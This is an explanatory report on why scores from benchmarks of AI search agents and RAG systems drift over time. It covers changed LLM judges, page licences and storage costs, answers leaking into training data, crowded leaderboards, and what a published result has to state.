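Replacing a judge can change a score even if the answers stay the same. People had accepted about 13% of the answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of CRAG's two judges, marked wrong. When GPT-4 Turbo answered with 50 pages and the knowledge graph, the two judges marked an average of 30.1% of its answers wrong. If GPT-3.5 Turbo alone marked about the same share wrong and a better judge corrected those mistakes, about 3.9% of the answers would go from −1 to 1. That would add 7.8 points to the score from that judge and 3.9 to the average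 of the two. The real change would probably be smaller, because GPT-3.5 Turbo presumably also accepted some wrong answers.

While the old judge still works, maintainers should save every system's answers, grade them with both judges, and compare both sets of grades with human labels for a sample of the answers. If the new judge is good enough, they can regrade all the saved answers and publish the results as a new series. Once the old judge is gone, they can still compare the new one with the human labels, but they can't add new systems to the old series. Choosing an open model as the judge and keeping a copy of its weights avoids most of this work.

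### Permission to keep the pages, and the cost

Web pages in a frozen collection usually remain under copyright. Ning and colleagues write that the ClueWeb22 licence limits the pages to research use and reflects copyright conditions. A company that wants to test a commercial product should check whether its test counts as research. Researchers who sign the licence can download the pages and run DeepResearchGym's search themselves with code from Ning and colleagues. Their tests could then continue even if the free hosted service closed.

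Deep Research Bench depends more on its owner, FutureSearch, which asks people who want to run its benchmarks to get in touch. If FutureSearch stopped offering them, outsiders would probably be unable to repeat a score.

A local copy of a web-scale index takes a lot of space. DeepResearchGym's embedding model turns each document into 1,024 numbers, which take up 4,096 bytes at the usual 32 bits each. The vectors for ClueWeb22's 87 million English pages therefore need about 356 GB, and those for FineWeb's 180 million documents about 737 GB. The text and the links between documents need more space still, and computing the embeddings costs money. Vectors of the same length for BrowseComp-Plus would need only 0.4 GB. Many more people can preserve small collections, although these are less realistic.

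Newer crawls can be larger. Common Crawl (2026) collected 2.10 billion pages in June 2026. The compressed archive is 82.68 TiB with the original HTML and 5.69 TiB as plain text. Vectors of the same length for all the pages would take about 8.6 TB, so a new test would probably use only part of the crawl.

### How a test ages

Public answers can enter training data, which may be one reason GPT-5 could answer 26% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without searching. Developers sometimes publish a training cutoff, the date when a model's training data should end, but it is only a rough guide. FutureSearch examined cutoffs for Bench to the Future 3, a 2026 test in which agents use stored pages to forecast events that have since happened. Claude Opus 5's official cutoff is May 2026, close to the date of many questions, so its training data might have included some outcomes.

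FutureSearch asked the model about five hard-to-guess events from that month, such as the winners of Eurovision and the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. Its lead over other models was also no larger on questions close to its cutoff. For three models without published cutoffs, FutureSearch estimated the cutoff by asking about events with known dates and finding the last month each model could answer for. When asked directly for their cutoffs, two gave dates that were months off and the third never answered. Builders of other frozen tests could use the same method and leave out questions a model can answer from its training data.

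A model's newer training data can also conflict with old pages. CRAG includes a question about the cast of Ang Lee's latest film, with a query time from when that film was *Gemini Man*. The training data of a model from late 2026 may include *Gold Mountain*, and if the model doesn't use the query time, it could list the newer film's cast and lose a point for hallucinating. Newer data can also help: FutureSearch notes that Claude Opus 5 may have searched more precisely because its training data covered the news of spring 2026, even without the outcomes. This evidence is indirect. Running old and new models on the same questions, with and without the query time, would show how often newer training data causes errors.

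Finally, good systems can end up with scores too close to separate. The best score on the June 2026 Deep Research Bench leaderboard was 0.553, from Claude Opus 4.6, still well below the maximum of about 0.8 that FutureSearch's researchers estimated for the benchmark's original tasks. But if two agents get different results on 20% of the 169 tasks, the margin of error for the gap between their scores is about 0.07 with right-or-wrong scoring. More than a dozen other combinations of model and effort setting were within 0.07 of the leader. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.502 at the same effort setting as the leader, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

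### Hidden questions, new questions and new pages

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves | Comparison with old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep questions hidden | Answers entering training data | Outdated pages and crowded scores | Possible while the rest of the test stays the same |
| Write new questions | Known answers, and crowded scores if the questions are harder | New mistakes in the answers | Needs systems that have taken both tests |
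| Move old questions to new pages | Lost or unsuitable pages | Answers that models already know | Possible only on the questions that survive |

Results stay comparable for longest when the questions are kept secret. But outsiders can't check the answers, and testing a closed model means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

New questions solve the problem of known answers for a while. *DRAGOn* (2025) tests RAG systems on a collection that changes periodically. FutureSearch published results for the second edition of its forecasting test in April 2026 and for the third between June and August. Its own best system had an error score of 0.119 on the second and 0.116 on the third. The lower score isn't evidence of improvement, because the questions changed and the third edition's score also includes numerical forecasts. No other model appears on both leaderboards.

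*CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, uses a version of BrowseComp-Plus with new pages. The builders of this version split each question into steps and looked for evidence in ClimbMix, a web collection of 400 billion tokens that was not built for this test. They kept a question only if an automatic check, a separate agent and human reviewers all confirmed every step. To compare a new score with an old one, a researcher would have to recalculate the old score on only the questions that were kept, which requires the old result for each question.

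Zhu and colleagues recommend running some of the same systems on both versions of a test. If their scores all shift by about the same amount and their ranking stays the same, the maintainers can present the versions as one linked series. Otherwise they should treat them as separate tests.

Deep Research Bench is a rough example. It kept its name as it grew from 89 tasks to 91, the number in an earlier FutureSearch announcement, and then to 169. On the 89 tasks, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied at 0.46 with stored pages. On the 169, o3 scored 0.452 and Gemini 0.415. The new tasks may suit o3 better, but the agent's settings, the scoring and Google's ranking may also have changed. Two systems are too few to reliably convert old scores into new ones. Open models are best for linking scores between versions, because researchers can still run them after companies have withdrawn their closed models.

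### What a published result must state

Zhu and colleagues propose a minimum list for agent tests, covering what is under comparison, the versions and limits of each part, the scoring and the uncertainty. A hallucination test also needs separate rates for wrong answers and abstentions, and some check of what the model already knew. The table applies these requirements to Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.553, using FutureSearch's leaderboard and Epoch AI's *DeepResearchBench*, a description of the method:

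| Item | What readers can find | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| What is under test | A model inside a standard agent | None |
| Model and settings | Opus 4.6, high effort | Exact model release |
| Questions | 169 tasks, leaderboard of 10 June 2026 | Version number and list of changes |
| Pages and search | Stored pages in Google's live order | Version of the stored pages and dates of the searches |
| Agent | At most 50 actions, with tips the model chooses from a list | Version of the prompts and software |
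| Failed calls | Nothing | Rules for retrying |
| Grading | Different methods for different kinds of task | Version of any LLM judge |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | Number of runs and margin of error |
| Kinds of answer | One average score | Rates of wrong answers and abstentions |
| Prior knowledge | Nothing | Score without search, or a check for known answers |

FutureSearch reports confidence intervals and checks for prior knowledge in its forecasting test, so it could probably do both here. It could also take the missing versions and dates from its own records. But unless it saved the Google rankings when it ran the test, nobody can now find out which pages Opus 4.6 saw first.
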